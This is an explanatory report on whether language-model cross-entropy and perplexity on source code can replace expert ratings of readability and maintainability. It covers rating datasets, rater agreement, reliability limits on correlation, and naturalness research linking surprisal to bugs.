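# Can a language model's cross-entropy on code stand in for expert judgements of code quality?

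## What cross-entropy measures and what experts are asked to judge

Cross-entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how badly a probability model predicts a piece of text. When the text is a program and the model is a language model trained on large amounts of other code, cross-entropy is a single number for how unexpected the program is. A computer can calculate it for a source file in seconds. Judging the file's quality takes much longer, because an experienced developer has to read it, and a dependable verdict requires several developers. Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2021), in *Human-level ordinal maintainability prediction based on static code metrics*, describe thorough expert assessments as precise but slow and expensive, and automatic analysis as fast but imprecise. Researchers have therefore asked whether cross-entropy could replace expert judgement.

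### From token probabilities to a score

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. A token is the unit of text that the model predicts, often a part of a word or a symbol. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, applied the idea to programs. They wrote the probability of a program as a product with one factor per token, each factor being the probability of that token given the tokens before it:

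p(program) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁ t₂) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Hindle and colleagues estimated the factors by counting how often a token followed the few tokens before it in a large body of code. Current language models compute the same factors with a neural network that can use thousands of earlier tokens.

A language model can score code without generating any. Suppose a file contains a loop that begins `for(i=0;i<10;i++)`. Given the text up to and including `10`, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with a high one for the semicolon, a lower one for `&&` and a tiny one for `return`. A program generating code would pick one of these tokens and continue from there, whereas a program scoring code records the probability of the token the programmer actually wrote. The scoring program then moves to the next position, keeping the programmer's text even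 if the model gave another token a higher probability. This is called teacher forcing, and Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, point out that under it the model is "not asked to generate code".

Dillmann, Siebert and Trendowicz (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models for assessing code maintainability*, calculated cross-entropy by comparing the next-token probabilities of ten models with the text of existing Java classes, although their phrase "generated by" can suggest that the models wrote the code. The calculation takes little time. The fastest model processed 304 classes in 14 seconds, and the slowest, a version of Code Llama with 13 billion parameters, took 14 minutes and 21 seconds. They excluded models that predict a masked token from the text on both sides, because such a model has to run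 once for every token. A small one took almost 58 minutes, while a left-to-right model seven times its size took 50 seconds.

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal(tᵢ) = −log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token that was certain to come has a surprisal of 0 bits, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. Cross-entropy, "the score" for short, is the average surprisal over the n tokens of the code, and perplexity turns that average back into a number of choices:

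H = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = 2ᴴ

Take a piece of code with four tokens.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal in bits | Surprisal in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4 | 2.773 |
| Average | | 2 | 1.386 |

The four surprisals add up to 8 bits, half of which come from the fourth token. The cross-entropy is therefore 2 bits per token, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time, which is how *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) interprets perplexity.

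*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) calculates perplexity from the joint probability of the tokens, here 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/256. This product shrinks with every added token, whatever the code is like, so the paper takes the n-th root, here 1/4, and inverts it, which again gives 4. For a single token the formula reduces to 1/p, so the four tokens have perplexities of 2, 4, 2 and 16. Their arithmetic mean is 6, so averaging token perplexities does not give the perplexity of the whole sequence.

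The last column of the table uses natural logarithms, which give cross-entropy in nats. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so 2 bits are 1.386 nats. Perplexity is then e raised to the power of the cross-entropy, and e^1.386 = 4. Perplexity is the same in either unit as long as the base of the exponent matches the base of the logarithm. Several studies report nats, often without naming the unit. Dillmann and colleagues used the standard loss function of the PyTorch software library, which uses natural logarithms. Their average score over the same 304 classes was 0.602 nats (0.87 bits) with the largest Code Llama model and 4.267 nats (6.16 bits) with a small model called CodeGPT. The corresponding perplexities are about 1.8 and 71.

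A score therefore depends on both the code and the model. Models' scores differ partly because some models predict code better, and partly because of how the text is split and the scores are averaged. According to Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the way a model splits text into tokens directly affects its perplexity. Suppose a model splits the name `retryCount` into two pieces with surprisals of 5 and 1 bits. That is 6 bits per name but 3 bits per piece. *Maybe Deep Neural Networks are the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code* (2019) handles this by splitting each code token into subword units but still averaging over whole code tokens.

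Cross-entropy also depends on how much preceding text the model can see. A simple way to handle a file longer than the model's input window is to cut it into separate chunks, but the model then has little context for predicting the first tokens of each chunk. In Hugging Face's example, the older language model GPT-2 has a perplexity of 19.44 on an English test text cut this way, and 16.44 when the chunks overlap by half. Dillmann and colleagues cut their classes into separate chunks, with windows from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens depending on the model.

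Reading researchers used surprisal before anyone tried it on code quality. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) traces it to Hale (2001) and Levy (2008) and notes that it predicts reading times and neural activity well. The paper also criticizes surprisal for depending only on the probability of the next word, which leaves out why that probability is low. Surprisal also underpredicts the trouble readers have with garden-path sentences, which lead them into a wrong analysis that they must then undo. It should leave out the same information in code, where an unusual variable name and a baffling condition can have the same surprisal.

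### What the experts judge

An expert rating is an experienced developer's judgement of a piece of code, usually on a short agree-disagree scale. Dillmann and colleagues used ratings from *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020). For each Java class, experts gave one of four answers, from strongly agree to strongly disagree, to five statements about it: that it is easy to read, that its meaning is clear, that it is complex, that someone should break it up into smaller parts, and that it is maintainable overall. None of the statements is about how usual or expected the code is, so if cross-entropy tracks the answers, it does so indirectly.

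The first statement is about readability, how easily a reader can get through the code's text. Names, line length and indentation all affect it. The second is about understandability, how well readers grasp what the code does. *How do Developers Improve Code Readability?* (2023) cites Posnett and colleagues, who liken readability to the analysis of syntax and understandability to the analysis of meaning. Rong and colleagues explain why the two can diverge. A tidy method may still be hard to understand because it calls an unfamiliar library, depends on something not visible in the method or has a misleading name. A developer who recognises the pattern in a structurally complicated method may understand it easily. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022), a survey of the field, also reports evidence that readability and understandability do not necessarily correlate.

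Maintainability is broader still, covering how easily developers can change the code and keep it working. The international standard ISO 25010, as reproduced by the software architecture site arc42, defines it by how effectively and efficiently the "intended maintainers" can make modifications. By that definition, the same class may be maintainable for one team and much less so for another.

Researchers do not keep to these distinctions. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) collects overlapping definitions, including Buse and Weimer's widely used definition of readability as a human judgement of how easy a text is to understand. Under that definition, a "readability" score partly measures understandability. What participants in a study did is therefore a safer guide to what it measured than the term in its title.

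### Ratings, comprehension and later outcomes

Studies differ more in the kind of evidence they use than in their vocabulary, though they all call what they measure quality. Some ask experts what they think of the code. Others test whether readers understand it, by timing them as they predict its output or answer questions. Others look at what later happened to the code, such as whether it turned out to contain a defect or whether a project accepted a change.

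Of the 54 studies that Oliveira and colleagues reviewed, 45 tested comprehension by measuring whether people gave correct answers or completed a task correctly, 30 asked for opinions, and 9 relied on opinions alone. Opinions and test results can differ widely. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) uses data from an earlier experiment in which students and professional developers said whether they understood a Java method and, if they did, answered three questions about it. Participants reported understanding the method in 304 of 440 cases, but in 227 of those 304 they missed at least one question. Rating one's own understanding is a different task from rating code for others, but these results are a reason not to treat an opinion as a test result.

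In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five professional engineers rank eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand, over three rounds in which the engineers saw and discussed each other's reasons. Then 44 students worked through the same methods, which produced 14 measures of comprehension. The researchers correlated each measure with the engineers' ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation was 0.86 for the time students needed to predict a method's output, 0.50 for their own ratings of its difficulty, and −0.37 for their accuracy on questions about syntax.

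Because there were only eight methods and only the five highest correlations were statistically significant, the exact order in the middle of the list means little. The gap between the highest and lowest correlations still seems meaningful. A score that predicted how quickly students work out an output might well agree with expert judgements, while one that predicted students' answers to syntax questions might be unrelated to those judgements.

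Later outcomes, such as defects and code changes, differ from expert judgements of quality. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* cites a finding by Ray and colleagues that code with defects had higher entropy than correct code, but even a clearly written function can contain a wrong constant. Schnappinger and colleagues note that most earlier attempts to predict maintainability used the number of changed lines in place of expert judgement, yet lines also change because customers want new features. Rong and colleagues used 171 pairs of methods from before and after a change that a reviewer had suggested to make the code easier to understand. Each pair shows that one reviewer preferred the change and the project accepted it, but nobody tested whether readers understood the new version better. Rong and colleagues therefore interpret these pairs separately from their comprehension tests. Similarly,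 showing that cross-entropy predicts defects or reading time does not yet show that it predicts what experts would say.

### What standing in for experts would require

To replace expert ratings, cross-entropy would have to rank code in the same order as experts do. The usual measure of this is Spearman's rho, a rank correlation that runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. Comparing only the order is reasonable because bits and agree-disagree answers have no common scale. Order also seems easier to predict than absolute ratings. De Silva and colleagues found that models trained to rate a single snippet on an absolute scale often failed to beat naive guessing, while models that compared two snippets, using judgements pooled over many people, beat it in 96.8 percent of the configurations they tried. A perfect match is too much to expect because experts often disagree with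 each other, as the Technical University of Munich says of the Schnappinger ratings.

The agreement between cross-entropy and expert ratings would also have to go beyond what code size explains. Size is easy to measure by counting logical lines of code, the lines left after removing comments and blank lines. It may also be a confounder, meaning that it affects both the score and the rating and so distorts the link between them.

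Finally, the agreement between cross-entropy and expert judgement would have to hold when the model, the programming language or the author changes. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) compares 18 models and ranks languages within each model, because it does not treat raw perplexity as comparable across models. Java, Go, C# and PHP had the lowest perplexity, and Shell, Perl, R, Ruby and C the highest. A company that set one perplexity limit for all its code would flag far more of its Shell scripts than of its Java classes, regardless of how experts would rate them. The author matters because language models now write a great deal of code, and a model's score for code from a similar model may not mean the same thing as its score for a person's code.

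A tool that only suggests where a reviewer might look first could work with less than this. How much to expect of the score depends on what one thinks it measures, and there are three main views. The most optimistic is that predictable code is better code, because models have learned good practice from their training data. This view builds on what Hindle and colleagues called naturalness, the predictability of code to a model trained on other code. A second view, which draws on experiments like those of Abdelsalam and colleagues, is that surprisal is informative only locally, at the operator or expression where a reader stumbles. The most sceptical view is that cross-entropy measures familiarity, meaning how closely the code resembles the model's training data, whether or not that data was good.

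## How experts rate code and how far they agree

When two experienced developers disagree about a class, no single score can match both of their ratings. How closely cross-entropy could match expert ratings therefore depends on how much the raters agree. Agreement varies a lot between datasets, and so does the raters' expertise, since some widely used ratings come from students.

### How researchers collected the ratings

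Schnappinger and colleagues recruited 70 professionals, including developers, quality analysts and researchers, from organisations such as Airbus, BMW and Oracle. Together they submitted 1,976 ratings of Java classes from five open-source and four commercial projects. The dataset contains the 519 classes that received at least three valid ratings, and the 304 open-source classes are public.

The researchers grouped each project's files by metrics such as size and nesting, then took proportionally more files from the small groups, because a random sample would have contained few unusual classes. The sampled classes therefore vary more than those in an ordinary project, which makes it easier for any measure to correlate with the ratings.

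Each expert saw one whole class at a time and answered the five statements on a four-point scale with no middle option. Experts also left 198 free-text remarks, including complaints about missing comments, commented-out code and long copyright notices. Dillmann and colleagues removed all comments before calculating the cross-entropy scores, which therefore leave out part of what the experts judged.

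The answers to the five statements are strongly correlated. Overall maintainability correlated at 0.80 with understandability and 0.72 with readability. Its correlations with the two negative statements, that the code is complex and that it needs breaking up, were −0.73 and −0.74. Each expert answered all five statements about a class together, so a general impression of the class may have influenced every answer. A score's correlations with all five statements are therefore closer to one test of the score than to five independent tests.

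To combine the experts' answers, Schnappinger and colleagues used a method that Dawid and Skene popularised with the example of several clinicians diagnosing the same patient. They first weighted each rating, giving it less weight if the expert answered suspiciously fast and none if the answers contradicted each other. The method uses the weighted ratings to estimate the most probable true answer for each class. It then compares each expert's answers with those estimates to see how often that expert errs, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

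This produces four probabilities for each statement. For a class called `ActorEditorWindow`, the statement on overall maintainability has a probability of 0.24 for "weakly agree" and 0.76 for "weakly disagree". Dillmann and colleagues interpret these figures as the chance that an expert would give each answer. But the Dawid–Skene method estimates the chance that each answer is correct, which can be close to 1 for an answer even if one of three experts disagreed with it.

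The answers also skew towards "strongly agree". On overall maintainability, that is the most likely answer for 174 of the 304 public classes, followed by "weakly agree" for 64, "weakly disagree" for 41 and "strongly disagree" for 25. A program that always answered "strongly agree" would be right 57 percent of the time. In about 40 percent of all pairs of classes, both classes have the same most likely answer, so the labels alone do not show which is better.

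Art of Illusion, a 3D modelling program, accounts for 18 of the 25 worst classes, the ones a company would most want to find. A score that only picked up that project's coding style could therefore look like a good detector of unmaintainable code.

Buse and Weimer, in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, collected far more ratings per item, but from students and on much smaller pieces of code. In late 2008, 120 computer science students at the University of Virginia each rated the same 100 Java snippets from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). Each snippet had three simple statements plus any surrounding comments or headers, and the average length was 7.7 lines. Buse and Weimer deliberately left readability undefined and averaged each snippet's 120 ratings. They kept the snippets short to remove context and complexity, so the averages mostly reflect how code looks line by line.

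Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues ran the comprehension experiment in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019), and De Silva and colleagues reused its data. The 63 participants, 13 of them professional developers and the rest students, each received up to eight methods from a set of 50, drawn from ten Java systems and roughly 30 to 70 lines long. Participants could search the web and open the other methods that the code called. Those who said they had understood a method answered three questions about it without seeing the code again. The questions covered the meaning of an identifier and the purposes of an internal call and an external component. Those who said they could not understand a method scored zero for it.

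Scalabrino and colleagues report 444 evaluations, about nine per method. In later studies that reuse the data, De Silva and colleagues count 440 evaluations and Rong and colleagues count 428.

| Study | Raters | Items | Task | How the answers were combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buse and Weimer | 120 students, all rating every item | 100 short Java snippets | Rate readability from 1 to 5 | Mean |
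| Schnappinger and colleagues | 70 professionals, at least 3 per class | 519 Java classes, 304 of them public | Respond to five statements on a four-point scale | Dawid–Skene probabilities |
| Scalabrino and colleagues | 63 students and professionals, about 9 per method | 50 Java methods | Say whether the method is clear, then answer three questions | Kept separate for each person |
| Arvan and colleagues | 5 professional engineers, all ranking every item | 8 Java methods | Rank by difficulty over three rounds | Mean rank |

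### How far the raters agree

In the Schnappinger study, two professionals rated the same class in 2,872 cases, and in 73.4 percent of them they differed on at least one of the five statements. The rate is this high because five statements give two raters many chances to differ. If agreement on each statement were independent of the others, 77 percent agreement per statement would produce the same rate.

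In 17.2 percent of the pairs, the two experts were more than one step apart on average, and in 36 pairs they were more than two steps apart. One expert strongly agreed that a class was readable, clear and maintainable, while another strongly disagreed that it was readable or maintainable. Schnappinger and colleagues examined the class and found simple methods next to complex ones and obscure variable names next to good documentation, so there was a case for either view. Among raters from one company, only 9.9 percent of pairs were more than one step apart. Shared habits or familiarity with the same kind of software might explain this, but other groups showed no such effect.

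The Virginia students agreed moderately on the order of the snippets and poorly on the exact ratings. On average, a student's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the group mean. Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two sets of ratings match exactly beyond chance, was only 0.18. Kappa counts a near miss as a disagreement, so it is lower when one rater is stricter than another, even if both put the snippets in the same order. Agreement was higher among third- and fourth-year students (about 0.6) than among first-years (below 0.5), although graduate students did not fit this trend.

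Experienced engineers can agree much more closely under favourable conditions. Arvan and colleagues had their five engineers describe in writing what each of the eight methods did before ranking them. The methods were all 18 to 22 lines long, which kept size from influencing the order. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.74 when the engineers worked alone, 0.85 after they had read each other's reasons and 0.93 after a discussion. For five raters, W values of 0.74 and 0.93 correspond to average rank correlations of about 0.67 and 0.92 between pairs of engineers.

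Some of that rise may be conformity, although the engineers took part anonymously and did not have to agree. They agreed on the two easiest and the two hardest methods, but the middle of the ranking stayed less certain. Five developers also agreed on a clear-cut case in *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026), where they all gave the lowest possible readability rating to a compact program that works out the day of the week using numbers hidden in a string of characters. Four established readability models placed the same program between the 74th and 92nd percentiles.

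### Readability as a personal judgement

If much of the disagreement comes from stable personal taste, a model adapted to a developer's taste should predict that developer's ratings better than a general model. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the Virginia snippets and on a set of 200 Java methods, each with ratings from the same nine students. It sorts every rating into unreadable, neutral or readable, and scores predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions.

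A hypothetical general model that always gives a snippet's most common label averaged an F1 of only 0.53 on the 200 methods and 0.39 on the Virginia snippets when it had to predict individual ratings. Knowing the majority rating, even perfectly, is therefore a poor way to predict one person's rating. Some raters gave a four-line fragment of parser code the top rating and others the bottom one, perhaps because it was concise but had cryptic names and no indentation.

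For the personalised version, the researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, three of a developer's own ratings as examples. It scored 0.38 on the 200 methods and 0.34 to 0.35 on the Virginia snippets. An older general model based on measurable features of the code scored 0.39 and 0.37 on the same items. A newer language model or more examples might improve the personalised scores. The general model also had the advantage of learning from the other raters' answers.

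Some of what looks like differences in taste may be carelessness or chance. Vitale and colleagues drew 384 pairs of snippets from each dataset and, for each pair, compared the ratings that one randomly chosen student had given the two snippets. They called the ratings inconsistent if they could find no reason for them in the code, not even one they disagreed with. By this test, 32 percent of the pairs from the Virginia data and 23 percent from the other set were inconsistent. The judgement is partly subjective, and two of the researchers initially disagreed on 6 and 15 percent of the pairs. Vitale and colleagues note that such errors in individual ratings matter little for the average over many raters, which is what a general score would have to predict.

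Raters may agree more when they have similar backgrounds. Vitale and colleagues describe a study by Sergeyuk and colleagues in which ten Java developers with similar backgrounds rated 30 snippets written by a language model. Their agreement was moderate to good.

### What noisy ratings do to a correlation

Random error in ratings pulls down their correlation with anything else, including a perfect measure of quality. The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between the items. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and the standard formula for attenuation is:

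observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the score)

Cross-entropy has almost no random error, since the same model gives the same text the same score. We can assume a reliability of 0.95 to allow for arbitrary differences, such as where a long file is cut. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the true correlation is 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.95), or about 0.34.

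Averaging several raters makes the ratings more reliable, because their individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters when one rater has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The Virginia data give a rough value for r. The mean of 120 students' ratings contains very little individual error, so the square of one student's correlation with it (0.55² ≈ 0.30) approximates the reliability of a single student's ratings. The table shows what this value implies for panels of different sizes, assuming the score itself has no error.

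| Raters per item | Reliability of the average | Highest correlation a perfect score could reach | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 120 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Most classes in the Schnappinger dataset have only three or four ratings. If each expert was as reliable as one Virginia student, three experts would have a combined reliability of 0.56, and a perfect score could correlate with the labels at 0.75 at most. If each was as reliable as an engineer in the first round of the Arvan study (0.67), the combined reliability would be 0.86 and the maximum correlation 0.93. These limits are approximate because the Dawid–Skene method is not a plain average, but they leave room for a much stronger correlation than 0.34.

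Matching a single rater is easier than matching a panel. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich say that the average distance between one expert and the consensus can serve as the human benchmark for prediction models. By similar reasoning, Buse and Weimer called their readability metric "just as good" as a human, because its rank correlation with the students' average was 0.71, while the typical student's was only 0.55. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two or three students would also achieve 0.71, so a measure can beat a typical rater and still be a poor replacement for a panel.

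Noise in the ratings also doesn't explain every weak result. The readability model of Wang and Barr reaches an average rank correlation of about 0.63 with human ratings across six datasets, which they report as the best so far. Some of these datasets may be too noisy to allow a much higher correlation. In the Virginia data, however, each average is based on about 120 ratings, so any shortfall must come almost entirely from the measure.

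Reliability also does not measure errors that raters share. If every expert marks down long classes without reading them closely, their ratings will agree well and the formula will count the shared habit as real variation. Adding more experts with the same habit will not remove the error.

### Tested comprehension and small samples

Code metrics have done badly at predicting tested comprehension, which might seem a firmer target than opinion. Scalabrino and colleagues collected 121 measures of the code, its documentation and the developers' experience, including cyclomatic complexity, lines of code and existing readability scores. Of the 73 left after they removed near-duplicates, 51 had a correlation below 0.1 in absolute value with every measure of understanding. They used Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which usually gives smaller values than Spearman's rho.

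The strongest correlations were only about 0.16 in size. In one of them, participants answered slightly fewer questions correctly about methods with higher textual coherence, which should have made the methods easier to follow. Models that combined several measures, including the developer's experience, reached a correlation of up to 0.37 with the share of correct answers, but their predictions were still off by about one question in three.

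Differences between participants explain part of this failure. Scalabrino and colleagues tried to predict each person's result, and results for the same method varied about as much between people as one person's results varied between methods. Among people who had read the same method, the share of correct answers (from 0 to 1) had an average variance of 0.13. The counts of correct answers that De Silva and colleagues give for these data imply a total variance of about 0.14, so differences between methods would account for only about 7 percent of the variation.

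The reliability of a single evaluation is therefore about 0.07, and that of the average of nine evaluations is about 0.4. Because the published variances are rounded, the second figure could be between about 0.25 and 0.5. Even a metric that perfectly captured the difficulty of every method could correlate with single evaluations only at about 0.2 to 0.3. The weak results for the 121 measures are thus weaker evidence against them than they appear, but they don't support any particular measure either.

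Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed five developers about four of the methods, but the interviews did not settle what makes code understandable. Four of the five did not fully understand the method that had scored lowest in the experiment, yet two of the five called it understandable. All five said the quality of identifiers was important, but they disagreed about much else, including whether the names in one of the methods were clear.

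Small samples also produce correlations by chance. An earlier version of the same experiment, with 324 evaluations, found that ten metrics correlated weakly with the time participants needed. With 444 evaluations, only one did. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* reports that the links between code metrics and understandability found in another experiment did not reappear when researchers repeated it with the same source code, but in a different country and with bachelor's instead of master's students.

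The fewer items a study has, the larger a correlation must be to reach statistical significance. With n items, a correlation is significant at the 5 percent level if its absolute value exceeds t / √(t² + n − 2), where t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For 50 items, t is 2.01, so the threshold is about 0.28. Rong and colleagues found correlations between perplexity and difficulty of 0.13 to 0.23 on the 50 methods, all below this threshold.

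A real relationship can still produce a correlation below the threshold. In the earlier example, noise reduced a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.34, which a study of 50 methods would find significant about 70 percent of the time. A true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.21, which the same study would find significant only about 30 percent of the time. With 304 classes, the threshold drops to about 0.11, so a correlation can be statistically significant but too weak to be very useful.

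## The view that predictable code is better code

A programmer can add one to a counter by writing `i = i + 1` or `i = 1 + i`. The computer does the same thing either way, yet nearly everyone writes `i = i + 1`. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* to ask why code is so repetitive when programming languages offer so many ways to write the same computation. They answer that people have to read code, and they recognise familiar forms more easily, which gives programmers a reason to keep to those forms.

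*A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) states a broader version of this idea, called the naturalness hypothesis. The hypothesis is that software is a form of human communication with statistical patterns similar to those of natural language, and that software tools can exploit these patterns. The survey links the patterns to developers' preference for conventional and familiar code, which is easier to understand and maintain.

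*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) treats a convention as one of several workable choices that everyone has come to expect. The choice may be arbitrary. An opening brace can go at the end of a line or on the next one, but once a team has settled on one place, a brace in the other distracts readers. Developers take conventions seriously enough that about a third of code reviews contained feedback on following them.

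On this view, a language model trained on a lot of code learns the conventions because they appear most often. A low-probability token then departs from habits that developers keep for each other's benefit, and so deserves a second look. Cross-entropy would measure how closely a whole file follows those habits. The argument holds only if most of the training code is good, and Allamanis and colleagues do write of their hope of learning from thousands of "well-written" projects.

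### Repetition as a choice

The first evidence came from Hindle and colleagues, who compared ten Java projects with two collections of English text. They repeatedly trained a model on 90 percent of the lines and calculated its cross-entropy on the other 10 percent. Cross-entropy was a little under 8 bits per token for the English texts and between 3 and 4 for the Java projects. With a gap of 4 bits, the model typically gave the right Java token about 16 times the probability it gave the right English word.

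Java's stricter grammar probably explains only part of why it is more predictable than English. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one Java project and measured its cross-entropy on the other nine. A model that had learned only Java's grammar would have predicted those projects as well as its own, but cross-entropy was always lower within a project than across projects. Part of the difference must come from names that only one project uses, but Casalnuovo and colleagues cite further evidence from their own earlier work. When they removed keywords, operators and punctuation from code, and the corresponding function words from English, the gap between code and English grew from roughly 2–5 bits to 4–8.

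Hindle and colleagues also used this regularity to improve the code suggestions in Eclipse, a popular programming environment. They measured how many keystrokes a programmer could save by accepting correct suggestions. Adding their model's guesses raised the saving by 61 percent when the programmer saw two suggestions at a time and by 27 percent with ten. This showed that code is predictable enough to be useful, but a correct suggestion saves the same typing whether the code is good or bad.

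Casalnuovo and colleagues came closer to measuring quality by asking whether programmers choose the more predictable form when an equally correct alternative exists. They took expressions from Java projects that their model had not seen and rewrote them without changing their meaning. Swapping the two sides of an addition or multiplication raised the average surprisal of the affected tokens by about 0.75 bits, and turning `a <= b` into `b >= a` raised it by about 1.2 bits. Exchanging variable names within a method raised it by about 0.7 bits for variables of the same type and 1.7 bits for variables of different types. Misplaced names clearly make code harder to read, so in this case at least, lower quality came with higher surprisal.

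Removing unnecessary parentheses made no significant difference to the model's surprisal on average, because it lowered surprisal in some places and raised it in others. Surprisal fell sharply without the parentheses around the number in `time / (1000.0)`, where they are clutter. Removing parentheses around a bit shift raised it sharply. Bit shifts are rarer, and many readers would have to look up their precedence.

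They then surveyed people recruited online. Sixty passed a short Java test and completed the survey, with a median of four and a half years' experience in the language. Each saw 80 pairs of lines that did the same thing and picked the line they preferred. Participants chose the line with lower surprisal in 61.9 percent of cases, where guessing would give 50 percent. The majority preferred the lower-surprisal line in 80 percent of pairs with swapped comparisons, 65 percent with swapped sums and products, 67.5 percent with removed parentheses, and exactly 50 percent with added parentheses.

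This is modest agreement on an easy task. The researchers picked the pairs in which rewriting changed the surprisal most, so ordinary pairs would probably show less agreement. The two lines in a pair also had the same meaning and differed only in one small detail, whereas experts who rate classes compare code that does quite different things.

Another explanation for the repetitiveness of code is that predictable code is easier to write. Casalnuovo and colleagues acknowledge this for natural language, where speakers choose predictable wording partly to help the listener and partly because it takes less effort to produce. The easiest code to write is often easy to read too, but copying and pasting a block saves the writer effort and leaves the reader with more to get through.

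### Buggy lines and rejected contributions

If unconventional code is more likely to be wrong, lines with bugs should have higher cross-entropy than other lines. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2016) tested this on ten open-source Java projects in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*. They collected 7,139 changes whose descriptions contained keywords such as "bug" or "fix", and counted every line that those changes deleted or altered as buggy. They trained their model on the other files of the same project, and it also picked up patterns from the file as it scored it. It therefore measured departures from the project's own habits rather than those of programmers in general.

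Buggy lines averaged 6.21 bits per token and other lines 5.34. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the variation among lines. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.26. If both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen buggy line would score higher than a randomly chosen other line about 57 percent of the time.

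The effect was larger for small fixes. When a fix touched only one line, the buggy line's entropy was about 2 bits above normal. Cohen's d rose to 0.61, which corresponds to about a 67 percent chance that a random buggy line has higher entropy than a random normal one. Ray and colleagues suspect that many lines in a large fix have nothing to do with the bug, because developers often bundle in other changes, and this would dilute the overall difference. But one-line fixes made up only about 15 percent of the total.

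After the fix, the average fell by about 0.7 bits, or 1.6 bits for one-line fixes. In the networking library Netty, a developer had called `setSuccess` where the rest of the file called `trySuccess`, and correcting it reduced the line's score from 5.96 to 1.34 bits. The view is most convincing in cases like this, because the model flagged a real mistake without any rule about these two methods. But the two versions of the line are equally easy to read, so an expert asked about readability would have no reason to rate them differently.

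Fixing another bug from Netty instead raised the line's score, from 2.70 bits to 8.45. A developer had copied a line that used `maxChunkSize` and forgotten to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The wrong line scored low because it resembled existing code. Bugs that stayed in the code for more than nine months had lower scores than bugs that developers fixed sooner, and fixing bugs that had lasted more than about two years did not reliably lower the score. Perhaps strange-looking bugs are easier to spot, in which case surprisal points mainly to bugs that people would soon find anyway.

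Ray and colleagues also tested whether cross-entropy could help reviewers find bugs. They sorted code by cross-entropy and measured how quickly a reviewer working down the list would find the known bugs. For whole files, they compared average cross-entropy with two statistical models, a logistic regression and a random forest, based on a file's history, such as its number of developers and earlier bugs. If the reviewer inspected 5 percent of the lines, cross-entropy beat the logistic regression by 30 percent and came within about 4 percent of the random forest. At 20 percent of the lines, the two models beat cross-entropy by 56.5 and 30.4 percent.

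For single lines the raw score was less dependable, because some kinds of line are always hard to predict. In several projects it did no better at the 5 percent level than picking lines at random, and sometimes it did worse. A method declaration gets a high score even if nothing is wrong with it, because it introduces a new name. A `for` loop gets a low score, although loops contain more bugs than import lines do. The researchers therefore compared each line with the average for its type and gave more weight to types that had contained more bugs in the past.

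This adjusted score did 93 percent better than chance on fixes of up to seven lines, when finding part of a bug earned partial credit. The advantage at the 5 percent level disappeared when fixes of every size were included and hitting any line of a bug earned full credit. Random inspection does well under those rules because it easily hits one line of a large fix.

The adjusted score also performed about as well as PMD and FindBugs, two widely used tools that search code for known error patterns without running it. The comparison covered bugs reported after 30 releases of five projects. Within each priority level, sorting the tools' warnings by the adjusted score worked significantly better than keeping the tools' own order. Cross-entropy therefore improved an existing method, though the score also used line types and bug history. Nobody in the study used the list to look for bugs, so the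 saving in reviewers' time is hypothetical.

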